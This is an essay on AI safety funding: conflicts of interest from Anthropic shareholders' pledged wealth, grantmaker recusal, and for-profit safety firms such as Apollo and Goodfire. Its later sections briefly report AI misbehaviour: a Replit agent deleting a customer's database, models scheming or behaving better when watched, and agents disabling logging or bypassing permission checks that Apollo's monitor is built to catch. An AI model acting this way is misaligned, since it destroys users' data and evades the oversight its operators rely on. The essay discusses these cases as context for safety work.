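Anthropic's wealth carries a different risk, which is that future donations could shrink or stop. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, who leads a project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, points out that employees earned their shares legitimately, so nobody would have grounds to demand past donations back even if the AI industry crashed. But a nonprofit that hires 30 people because it was promised a gift of shares could end up in much the same position as FTX's grantees if that gift shrank or never arrived.

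### When grantmakers know the applicants

Anyone who can judge an obscure research proposal probably knows the person who wrote it. The grantmaker may have worked with the applicant, live with one of her colleagues, or hope to work for her one day. The Long-Term Future Fund proposed rules for such ties in a 2020 draft, *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*. The draft supplemented a more general policy, also unfinished, that barred managers from voting for grants to their own employers.

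Under the draft, a manager had to step aside from a decision if the applicant was a close relative or was her partner, currently or in the past year. Weaker ties required only disclosure. A manager could still vote if she shared a house with the applicant, or if her partner or a very close friend worked for the applicant, but the fund would publish the connection if it made the grant. Managers also had to disclose close friendships with applicants, which the draft defined as spending roughly four hours a month together, but not ordinary friendships.

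Some readers thought that managers should always step aside when a close friend applied. The drafter replied that only one or two managers usually knew enough to assess a given proposal, and that the whole fund could not spend more than about an hour on each grant. If the best-informed manager stepped aside, the grant would probably fail. This would hurt applicants who had worked with a grantmaker and give grantmakers a reason to avoid the people they found most promising.

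Another participant suggested that a recused manager could still tell her colleagues what she knew and leave the vote to them. This seems the better rule for all but the smallest grants. Five extra hours of review by a colleague whose time costs $100 an hour would cost less than 1% of a $60,000 grant. But the review achieves little when no colleague understands the research, and the fund then has to rely on disclosure.

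Participants also disagreed about whether the Long-Term Future Fund should copy Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had stopped publishing most of its conflicts of interest because of the cost. One objected that Open Philanthropy advised a handful of wealthy people who could ask about conflicts privately, while the fund's donors had only what it published.

The policy records the fund's thinking in 2020, and its drafter expected to revise it, so it may not match the fund's current rules. It also predates Anthropic and does not clearly cover a manager who owns Anthropic shares and has to assess a proposal from one of the company's critics. Any grantmaker in the field now needs a rule for that case, and the simplest is for shareholders to recuse themselves.

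### Mechanize and the training of capabilities workers

Donors who pay for someone's early career cannot control what they do next. In April 2025 three former Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to automate all work. It does capabilities work, building simulated workplaces where AI companies can train their agents. Besiroglu was the Epoch leader who had answered complaints about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath.

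The announcement angered people who had supported Epoch in the hope that its research would help society prepare for AI. Open Philanthropy, which funded AI projects mainly to reduce catastrophic risk, had been Epoch's largest donor. Critics complained that money meant for AI safety had paid for the expertise and reputation that the three founders were now using to speed up AI development.

This description is fair, but the harm depends on what the founders would have done without Epoch. All three could probably have found capabilities work anyway. Donors also had some warning, because the founders had argued in public that fears of an AI catastrophe were exaggerated, and Epoch presented itself as a research group studying trends in AI. The donors got something lasting for their money, since Epoch's published data remain available to everyone, including people who want to slow AI down.

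The case also can't show how often this happens. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research and only about 1% were doing capabilities work. The true share doing capabilities work is probably higher, because many alumni did not reply and those who had moved to capabilities work may have been the least eager to tell their old programme.

Suppose a programme trains 100 people, of whom 70 go into safety work and 10 into capabilities work. If 30 of the 70 and 5 of the 10 would have done the same without it, the programme has added 40 safety workers and 5 capabilities workers. Most donors would accept that trade, unless they think one capabilities worker does as much harm as eight safety workers do good.

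A funder could ask what a grant would have achieved if the recipient left the field a year later. A grant for a public dataset would still have produced the dataset, while a grant for six months of private study might have produced nothing for anyone else. Asking this would be more useful than making grantees promise never to do capabilities work, because such a promise would be hard to enforce and would punish people for changing their minds.

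### Holden Karnofsky's conflict of interest

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which in 2017 recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. He joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and five colleagues founded Anthropic.

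In 2023 he stepped back from running Open Philanthropy to work directly on AI risk, including safety standards for AI companies. He said his wife had made a pledge, not legally binding, to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He said he regularly opened meetings by disclosing the conflict of interest if he was not sure the other person knew. He thought he might have to limit himself to giving advice, or not work on standards at all.

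In 2024 he moved to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, where he said he would have no authority over grants. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. According to Transformer, he led the 2026 rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models. Outsiders can now see more easily that he is not a neutral adviser, but his role also gives him more influence over a company in which his family owns shares.

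In the 2024 exchange with Adam Scholl described earlier, Karnofsky argued that his marriage would leave him with a conflict even if the family sold its shares. He also said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the shares' value.

The family's stake is worth much more now. Anthropic was worth a little under $20 billion when he wrote this. Financial Express lists about 241 million shares, including some options, for Daniela Amodei at the end of September 2026. At the listing price, her holding alone was worth about $20 billion before exercise costs, more than the whole company was worth when he wrote.

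The pledge to charity reduces this conflict less than one might expect. Suppose Anthropic paused development and its shares fell by 30%. The family would lose about $6 billion, made up of about $1.2 billion they planned to keep and $4.8 billion they planned to give away. If they care a great deal about the causes they support, the second loss could matter more to them than the first. A generous shareholder can therefore feel a moral reason to keep the share price high, and may find that reason harder to distrust than a selfish one.

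Karnofsky's claim about what he advocates is difficult to check. A pause would hurt the shares, but Transformer reports that he has also argued for "risk-reducing things that don't slow [AI companies] down", which would cost shareholders little. Those measures may still be the best available, but people who worry about his motives won't be persuaded of that unless someone else makes the case.

### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

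The listing made Anthropic's founders and employees potential donors on a scale new to the field. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of money: the founders' pledges, company-matched gifts from employees, and a fund that Anthropic owns.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their personal equity to charity, a total of about $112 billion at the listing price. In its filing, the company describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled on timing, amounts or recipients. They would lose little power by giving. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that a founder could give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing and still help decide how the founders use their controlling vote.

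About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees give, and one for each share that newer staff give. If a longer-serving employee gives shares worth $1 million, charities receive shares worth $4 million. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* points out that other shareholders bear that cost.

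Pledging also gives employees some influence over the company. Anthropic issues staff a special class of shares that carry votes only on certain matters. According to Mowshowitz, employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. The votes matter because, on his reading, founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The third source is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which started with 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out because of AI. The company rules out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. That rule does not cover the company's other money, and Canelakes reports that Anthropic has given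 $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, reportedly the listing price. If the shares rose from $83 to $124.50 and the board added the full amount, the fund would grow from about $70 billion to about $148 billion. The arrangement lets the public share in Anthropic's success, but anyone hoping for money from the fund also has a reason to want the company to grow quickly.

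The table shows what each source was worth on 23 November 2026, when the shares closed at $87.64. The figures for employees and the match are TechCrunch's estimates, as reported by Canelakes, adjusted to that price.

| Source | Approximate value | Main uncertainty | When large gifts could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Founders can change their minds | Partly from May 2027, fully by November 2027 |
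| Employees' pledged shares | $21 billion | Employees may not follow through | Spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | $49 billion | Depends on employees' gifts | As employees give |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has not said who will govern it | No timetable yet |

The dates follow from the lock-up, which prevents many employees from selling or giving away most of their shares. It lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, and could end earlier after certain quarterly results. The money may then take longer to reach a working charity, because many donors will probably use donor-advised funds. These accounts give donors tax relief when they put money in and let them recommend grants later, with no minimum they must grant each year.

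It is unclear how much AI donors will give. In an Associated Press report, the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did. Some organisations are already acting in anticipation. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work.

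### Whether the money will soften criticism

Critics fear that this money will weaken the organisations that are supposed to hold Anthropic to account. They argue that if 5% of the employees' gifts and the match went to AI safety nonprofits over ten years, those nonprofits would receive about $350 million a year. That could easily make Anthropic's staff the main donors to many small organisations.

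It is uncertain how much Anthropic's donors will give, and much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety, such as malaria prevention, animal welfare or their old universities. Governments and foundations without ties to AI companies also fund safety work. But the largest existing donor, Coefficient Giving, is not fully independent of Anthropic. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who were early investors in Anthropic. According to KSL, they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

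The argument then holds that donors from one company will favour similar organisations, because they share colleagues, information and a financial interest, and many will take advice from the same people. Even without coordination, groups that help Anthropic assess its models could raise money more easily than groups that want it to stop. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests.

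A donor might refuse to fund PauseAI US for other reasons, such as a belief that protests don't work. Anthropic's employees also disagree with one another, and two of them publicly supported Jacob Coxon when he resigned with a warning about AI. But donors can still shape the field if they lean the same way on average. If 80% of them avoid groups that call for a pause, those groups will struggle even if the other 20% give generously.

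Relying on donations from an AI company's staff could influence what a nonprofit publishes. Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million a year and receives $6 million of it from Anthropic's staff. If it published a report critical of Anthropic and donors who gave a third of that money stopped giving, the nonprofit would lose $2 million and perhaps a fifth of its employees. Its director might choose a different subject for the next report without admitting to herself why.

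Medical research provides some evidence for this step. In 2017 Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, and found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely than others to have conclusions in its favour. Gifts from employees should have a weaker effect than sponsorship, because no single person decides whether to renew them and because many of the donors took their jobs out of worry about AI.

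If all this happened across the field, its agenda would narrow as researchers learned which questions attract money, and the public might stop trusting their answers. One critic quoted by Transformer warned that opponents could portray the recipients as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

This last step is the least certain, because AI safety already depends heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving. It has said that it provides too large a share of the field's funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Two thousand Anthropic employees making their own decisions could support a wider range of work than one grant-maker does, but they would add little variety if most followed Coefficient Giving's recommendations.

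The company and its likely beneficiaries have personal as well as financial ties. Neil "Buddy" Shah chairs the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. He was previously managing director of GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded. These ties are not improper, but they show how few people connect the company, its overseers and the charities its staff may support.

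Anyone will be able to check the argument's predictions within about five years. If it is right, wealth from Anthropic will provide a large share of safety nonprofits' income, perhaps more than 40%, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. If the share stays small, or if groups funded by Anthropic's staff help bring in rules that cost the company money, the fear will have been exaggerated.

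### Refusing, pooling, disclosing and capping

Refusing the money is the clearest protection. METR does this, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, does not currently accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. But Tarbell's donors include Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and may itself attract money from Anthropic's staff. An organization that refuses only direct gifts can therefore still receive such money through another donor.

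Refusing money also has drawbacks. A group that turns down $2 million a year may have to do without five researchers at $400,000 each. If only the most careful organisations refuse, the less careful ones will grow faster and may dominate the field. METR could afford its rule because other donors were eager to support it, but a little-known group with the same rule might have to close.

Pooled funds put managers between donors and recipients. Coefficient Giving invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join funds for particular causes, and Longview offers something similar. If 200 donors contribute to a fund and its managers choose the grants, a nonprofit that criticises Anthropic does not have to fear losing any one donor. The managers still have to keep the donors happy. A pool protects critics best if donors cannot withdraw their money, have no vote on grants, and hear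 about them only when the public does.

Disclosure takes little effort and lets others judge the risk. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the research group MIRI had no published policy in March 2026 on gifts from frontier company employees. Any of them could write one in a week. But readers of a disclosure still have to guess how much the money influenced the recipient, and a recipient can't name a donor it doesn't know. Donor-advised funds allow anonymous grants, so a nonprofit that wants to report its income from AI company staff would have to refuse anonymous gifts above a certain size.

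A cap on donations from any one source limits how much that source can affect a nonprofit. If the nonprofit with a $10 million budget took no more than 20% of it from Anthropic's staff, losing a third of those donors would cost it about $670,000 instead of $2 million. The cap has to apply to the combined donations of everyone whose wealth comes from the same company, because 60 employees who each give 1% of the budget together provide 60% of it. Caps are hardest on new organisations, which often begin with a single donor, so a cap could start after an organisation's first two or three years.

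A charity is more independent if its donors give the money up front. A donor who gives $5 million a year for ten years can stop if she dislikes a report, but if she gives the whole $50 million at the start, she cannot take it back. The charity should also sell donated shares as soon as it can. If it keeps $50 million of Anthropic stock, a 30% fall would cost it $15 million, so its staff would have much the same conflict of interest as Anthropic employees.

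These precautions matter little for a charity that buys bed nets, since its work doesn't affect Anthropic's share price. A group that does technical research and publishes its methods could reasonably accept donations from Anthropic's staff if it caps and fully discloses them. Organisations that judge whether Anthropic's models are safe, or campaign over how governments should regulate the company, have the strongest reason to refuse. Donors without money in AI could do the most good by supporting those organisations first, because Anthropic's staff can pay for almost everything else.

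## Companies that sell AI safety for profit

A safety organisation can sell products or services instead of relying on donors. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, charges for its tests and also sells software that monitors AI agents and blocks dangerous actions. Other firms sell red-teaming, computer security or tools for looking inside models. These companies can grow without persuading a foundation to fund them, but they have to build what customers want, which may not be what would do most to prevent severe harm.

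### What customers will pay for

Carol, who works with the donation platform Manifund, notes in *Don't default to nonprofit* that companies earn money only from excludable goods, which a seller can withhold from people who don't pay. Users must also be able to pay. Software that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files meets both conditions. A mathematical result about how advanced AI systems behave would help everyone, including people who paid nothing, so hardly anyone would buy it.

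Customers who do buy safety buy the amount that suits them. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes software that checks each action a coding agent is about to take. Fixed rules settle about 55% of actions, a cheap AI model screens the rest, and a stronger model makes the final decision on the suspicious ones, about 6% of the total. The default version adds 3% to 5% to the cost of running the agents and caught 92.9% of the most serious simulated failures in Apollo's own tests. A cheaper version adds 1% to 3% and caught 88.4%.

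Suppose a bank spends $1 million a year on coding agents and wants a monitor to catch their serious failures. The default version of the monitor costs roughly $20,000 a year more than the cheaper version, and misses 71 of every 1,000 serious failures instead of 116. The bank will choose the default version if it expects the extra catches to save it more than the difference in price. It will count the loss of its own data, but not the harm to another company that one of its agents attacks, unless a court would make it pay. Apollo admits that buyers find it hard to estimate what preventing a bad action is worth, even when they would be the victims.

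A customer's willingness to pay is therefore a good guide to severe risk in only two cases. Either the customer would suffer much of the harm and can tell whether the product works, or the method that stops everyday failures also stops rare, severe ones. The table applies these conditions to several kinds of safety work.

| Safety good | Who might buy it | What buyers have little reason to pay for |
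|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents | Companies that use agents | Preventing harm to outsiders |
| Red-teaming and other tests | AI companies and their business customers | Looking for dangers that would delay a product |
| Computer security | AI companies and other likely targets | Guarding models whose theft would mainly hurt others |
| Insurance | Companies that could face lawsuits | Preventing damage above the policy limit |
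| Theory about future systems | Almost nobody | Nearly all of it |
| Policy research | Governments and some companies | Advice that no client wants to hear |

Insurance looks promising because an insurer that charges careful customers less gives them a reason to be careful, and it has its own reason to check that they are. But if a policy pays out at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount from a $10 billion disaster as from a $50 million accident, so it will put most of its effort into preventing accidents that happen often enough to cost it money.

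Theoretical research usually needs grants. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created. The fund has more than £27 million and gives grants of £50,000 to £1 million for research in fields such as game theory and cryptography. OpenAI donated its $7.5 million with no say over which projects receive it. The company said it wanted to support ideas that would matter even if today's main methods stop working on more advanced systems.

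### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

In January 2026, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argued for selling safety in *The case for AGI safety products*. By AGI he means AI that can do safety research on its own, including projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He thinks the case is less clear for systems far beyond that level.

Hobbhahn first claims that in some areas, what customers want is close enough to what safety requires that a better product also reduces extreme risks. He lists testing, agent monitoring, red-teaming, computer security and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). He thinks the two have moved closer since late 2024, when researchers began to observe early versions of failures that theorists had predicted, such as models scheming against their instructions. Ordinary customers now see some of these problems too. In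 2025, for example, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's database.

He then argues that work on today's products will transfer to later systems. He expects the first AGI to be a scaled-up version of current AI, so a good monitoring or testing tool should need adapting rather than replacing. Some severe problems also resemble common ones. For example, access controls that keep out a thief can also restrain a model working against its owners. A company can learn quickly from common failures whether a method works, then apply the lessons to rare ones.

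Hobbhahn's third argument is about scale. If AI systems can do much of the work of testing and monitoring other AI systems, computing power may become a safety organisation's largest expense. He thought it might be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, and he guesses that investors provide such sums faster than donors. He also expects a large market because companies spend roughly 5% to 10% of their IT budgets on security, though he accepts that the share for AI safety could be much lower or higher.

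Hobbhahn argues that even if safety is profitable, people who care about it shouldn't leave it to ordinary businesses, because those businesses would come too late. Most customers ask for protection after something has hurt them, but some AI disasters must not happen even once. He also thinks a firm that wanted only profit would struggle to hire people who understand these risks, and would drop safety work when something else paid better.

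### Demand is easier to show than transfer

Hobbhahn wrote that nobody had yet verified the demand for safety monitoring. There is now more evidence that customers will pay for safety. In August 2026 Alice (2026), a New York company that tests and protects AI models, announced a $140 million investment and said its yearly revenue was approaching $100 million. It names Anthropic and Google among its clients. Not all of the revenue comes from AI, because Alice also protects online platforms from abuse.

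Alice's success is also some evidence against the claim that ordinary businesses come too late. The company spent almost a decade tracking fraud and extremism online and could use that experience when AI companies needed help. But much of its work concerns people who attack or misuse models, a problem its clients already have. Such a company might not have studied models that deceive their own developers before a client asked.

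Sales figures don't help judge whether the work transfers to more dangerous systems, and Apollo's own research gives some reason for doubt. Apollo Research explains in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it has made testing current models its second priority because those tests can't show what the next generation will do. It expects future models to be much harder to align, and it has found that models appear better behaved when they reason about being watched. A monitor that reliably catches careless agents might therefore miss one that is trying to avoid detection.

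Apollo has tried to design for this. Its software looks for deleted files, leaked data, and agents that switch off logging or get around permission checks. It also scores an action partly by what it reveals about whether the agent is still following instructions. Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026) describes plans to move from monitoring single coding agents to monitoring teams of agents and eventually whole companies of them. These features make some transfer likely, but nobody has measured how much. Hobbhahn himself says his argument should not convince people who think safety needs a theoretical breakthrough.

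### An example of spending and transfer

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on its products, and 20% of that work also helps to reduce severe risks. A nonprofit spends $2 million a year, and 80% of its work helps. The company does $2 million worth of work that helps, and the nonprofit does $1.6 million worth. If only 10% of the company's work helped, its total would fall to $1 million. The two would be equal if 16% of the company's work helped.

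Growth in the company's spending can hide a decline in the share that transfers, for example if spending rises by a fifth each year while the share falls by four percentage points.

| Year | Company's spending | Share that transfers | Work that reduces severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million | 20% | $2.0 million |
| 2 | $12.0 million | 16% | $1.9 million |
| 3 | $14.4 million | 12% | $1.7 million |
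| 4 | $17.3 million | 8% | $1.4 million |

By the fourth year the company has grown by 73% and probably looks like a success to its investors and staff, but it does less than the nonprofit to reduce severe risks.

The comparison also depends on what would have happened to the money otherwise. If another safety group would have received the nonprofit's $2 million and done $1.2 million worth of useful work, funding this nonprofit adds only $0.4 million worth. The company's investors would probably have put their $10 million into something unrelated to safety, which favours the company. But if a competitor would have built the same product a year later, the company has only brought the benefits forward by a year.

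Safety products can also speed up capabilities work. One reader told Hobbhahn that monitors might mainly make AI reliable enough for more businesses to buy, which would give AI companies more money to build stronger models. The reader suggested asking whether a capabilities team that cared only about profit would build the same product. Suppose $1 million of the company's spending speeds up capabilities work, and each of those dollars cancels a dollar of safety work. The company's first-year total then falls from $2.0 million to $1.0 million.

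Hobbhahn replied that his products were unlikely to push the frontier, since AI companies already employ hundreds of people to do that full-time. This is probably right for one small firm, but it is less reassuring if the market becomes as large as he hopes, because monitoring would then help make AI agents worth buying.

### How customers and donors distort the work

Hobbhahn's main worry about his own plan is what he calls "getting pulled sideways". A firm might start by selling safety tests to AI companies, then find that those companies pay more for capability tests, or for training environments like the ones Mechanize builds. If there are too few AI companies to support the business, it might turn to other customers whose problems have little to do with severe risks.

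Nearly every such step has a plausible justification. Capabilities work could pay for more safety research, and staff who build monitors for ordinary faults could learn to build better ones for dangerous faults. Hobbhahn thinks these arguments are sometimes true, but that people with a financial interest will find it hard to tell when. He says he worries about making this mistake himself.

Critics of for-profit safety work argue that founders should usually try a nonprofit first. They say that having to please donors distorts a nonprofit's work only slightly, because most donors also want to improve the world. Customers usually want to solve their own problems, so pleasing them distorts a company's work much more. These critics think a company's extra money and speed are worth little if it is working on the wrong problems, which is easy to do in AI safety without noticing.

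Defenders of companies reply that nonprofits can also drift towards prestigious publications or whatever grantmakers currently like. A research group can spend years on work that nobody uses, whereas a company with a useless product runs out of customers. Carol adds that nonprofits often wait three to twelve months between fundraising rounds, while a company can learn from its sales within days. Defenders also argue that governments can more easily require a safety measure once companies can buy it.

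Customers can tell whether a product solves their problem, so their feedback is valuable for something like a monitor that deletes fewer files by mistake, but they are poor judges of whether it would restrain a much more capable model. The critics are therefore right about the direction of the distortion, but its size depends on the product. It may be small for red-teaming and would be overwhelming for theory. Hobbhahn agrees that theory groups and most policy groups should not be companies.

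Carol acknowledges that donors get tax relief and investors don't. A donor who pays 37% tax can give a nonprofit $1 million of income or invest the $630,000 left after tax in a company, so the nonprofit starts with 59% more money. But Carol argues that a company could easily make up for this if it had an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold, which would make its expected size 1.9 times as large.

That calculation assumes the work stays equally useful as the company grows. Suppose 80% of the company's work reduces severe risks at its original size, but only 20% does if the company grows tenfold. Its expected useful work is then 0.92 units, against 1.27 for the nonprofit with its tax advantage. If the share stayed at 80%, the company would do more useful work than the nonprofit, with an expected 1.52 units.

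Donors may also have more money to give than in the past. A grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy replied to Carol that if funding becomes abundant, there may never have been an easier time to found an ambitious nonprofit. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI, received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, partly for computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero says it is a nonprofit so that it can resist pressure from markets and governments, though taking so much government money may make it harder to resist pressure from governments.

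Some nonprofits charge for their services without having investors. Manifund keeps 5% of donations made through its platform, so it earns more when donors find it useful. As another compromise, Hobbhahn suggests that a funder pay for six months of work before the founders choose a legal form. The money would become an investment if they had found a useful product, and a donation otherwise.

### Apollo becomes a company

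Open Philanthropy gave Apollo about $1.5 million to start up (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research*, 2023) and later granted it about $2.2 million (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research general support*). Apollo operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that handles money and legal duties for other projects. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

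Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its research and tests was growing too fast for a nonprofit to serve, and that it wanted to help shape a future market in AI safety. The venture capital firm 50Y led its first investment round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said its investors understand and support its mission. Donations still pay for part of its policy work and research.

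Apollo also created "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI. He has one of the board's three seats, and a second mission director will join if the board grows to six. Mission directors will therefore have at most a third of the votes, so the other directors can outvote them. Apollo says it is working on further safeguards.

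Donors had paid for the methods and software that the new company wanted to use. Apollo hired an outside firm to value this intellectual property, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining money on its original purpose, for example by helping build the field of AI evaluation.

An independent valuation is fairer than letting the founders set the price, but a young organisation's ideas are hard to value. Suppose the valuer decides on $2 million, and the company is later worth $500 million. The nonprofit has only its $2 million, while the founders, staff and investors share the gain. If the nonprofit had instead taken a tenth of the shares and kept that proportion, it would have $50 million. But the shares could also have become worthless, and while the nonprofit held them, it would have had a financial interest in their price rising.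 Apollo says it had warned its donors since 2023 that it might become a company.

Apollo does not yet seem to have shifted its work towards whatever sells best. Four months after the change, it was doing more basic research on why models scheme and was about to open a Washington office for its policy team, neither of which has many obvious customers. *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering* claims that many organisations now use its monitoring software, but gives no figures.

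Apollo has also helped its competitors. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes how the company looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems for monitoring coding agents. Those systems do much the same job as Apollo's software. Whatever this arrangement means for Apollo's independence as an evaluator, a firm that cared only about sales might have kept the weaknesses to itself and used them in its advertisements. But the tests also bring Apollo attention and good relations with two powerful companies, and less than a year is too short to judge how it will behave if sales disappoint.

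### Goodfire and the use of interpretability

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced that the company, a public benefit corporation in San Francisco, had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That investment is about 40 times what Apollo received in those two grants combined. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) dates the deal to February. The deal supports Hobbhahn's claim that investors will pay for safety research on a scale that donors rarely match.

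Goodfire's product is harder to classify than Apollo's. A press release carried by Venture Capital Access Online describes a platform that lets customers find and retrain the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. A customer could use it to remove a tendency to deceive, or to make the model better at writing advertisements. Better understanding of models may transfer well to future systems, but it may also help people build those systems.

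In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, Apollo and two other organisations work inside the company. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Goodfire will study how OpenAI trains its models and report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work could catch a dangerous tendency before training ends, and it could also help OpenAI fix ordinary faults more cheaply. Outsiders may learn little about either kind of problem.

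### What a public benefit corporation guarantees

Apollo, Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic are all public benefit corporations, but this legal form does little to force a company to put its mission first. Carol concedes this, though she thinks the form helps protect directors from investors who want more profit. In Delaware, where many US companies register, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose.

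Some founders doubt that being a public benefit corporation is worthwhile. One reader of Hobbhahn's argument pointed out that ordinary companies can also give up profit by claiming that doing so will help them in the long run. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, replied that none of its early investors had seemed to care that it was a public benefit corporation. If this is typical, founders lose little by choosing this form, but investors may not mind it because they expect it to change little.

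OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than directors of a public benefit corporation normally have. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, they are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. This rule came from OpenAI's agreement with Delaware's attorney general, who had the power to challenge its restructuring. A start-up that wants to make a binding promise would similarly need to give someone outside the company the power to enforce it.

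### OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of mission drift

Mission drift happens when an organisation gradually replaces its original purpose with whatever brings in money. People who distrust for-profit safety companies often cite OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work free from the need for a financial return. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any profit above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025. It also dropped the word "safely" from the description of its mission in its 2024 tax filing. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in 2024 that about half of the staff working on long-term risks had left.

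OpenAI argues that it could not have raised enough money to pursue its mission without these changes. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion and can appoint and remove the company's directors. It has promised an initial $25 billion for medical research and protection against AI risks. Its safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. OpenAI calls the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

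Critics reply that the OpenAI Foundation's power over the company means little if the same people run both. Transformer found that the two boards were almost identical when the change took effect. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have given the nonprofit more than half the shares, rather than about 26%. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has since joined the Foundation's board. He has the expertise to challenge the company on safety, but Bret Taylor still chairs both boards.

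OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators also fell short of what Sam Altman had promised in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that they would not have the same access as employees. OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the White House accord, which were weaker than Altman's promise.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety. In 2022 the company trained an early version of Claude but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It explained in 2023 that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI. It now competes to build the most capable models, and critics say it has joined the race it had hoped to slow.

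Anthropic argues that it has to build frontier models to study their dangers and influence how other companies behave. It has sometimes taken financial risks for its principles. In early 2026 it refused the US defence department's demand to drop limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, with a $200 million contract at stake. The department also threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, which could have driven away other customers. The refusal shows that commercial success has not removed all of Anthropic's principles, but it is not evidence that the company would slow down its main business.

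OpenAI's removal of the limits on investors' returns is the strongest evidence of drift at either company, because OpenAI had made a specific promise about money and changed it as the sums grew. Anthropic's original purpose was vague enough that people can disagree about whether the company has abandoned it. Even so, its reasons for holding back Claude in 2022 would sound strange coming from the company today.

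### Why firms that sell tools may behave differently

OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling powerful AI, so caution about releasing a model reduces their income directly. A firm that sells software for monitoring AI agents benefits from caution in one respect, because customers who fear their agents have more reason to buy the software. The firm still benefits when businesses use more AI, and it may be tempted to exaggerate the danger, but it does not have to release a dangerous model to survive.

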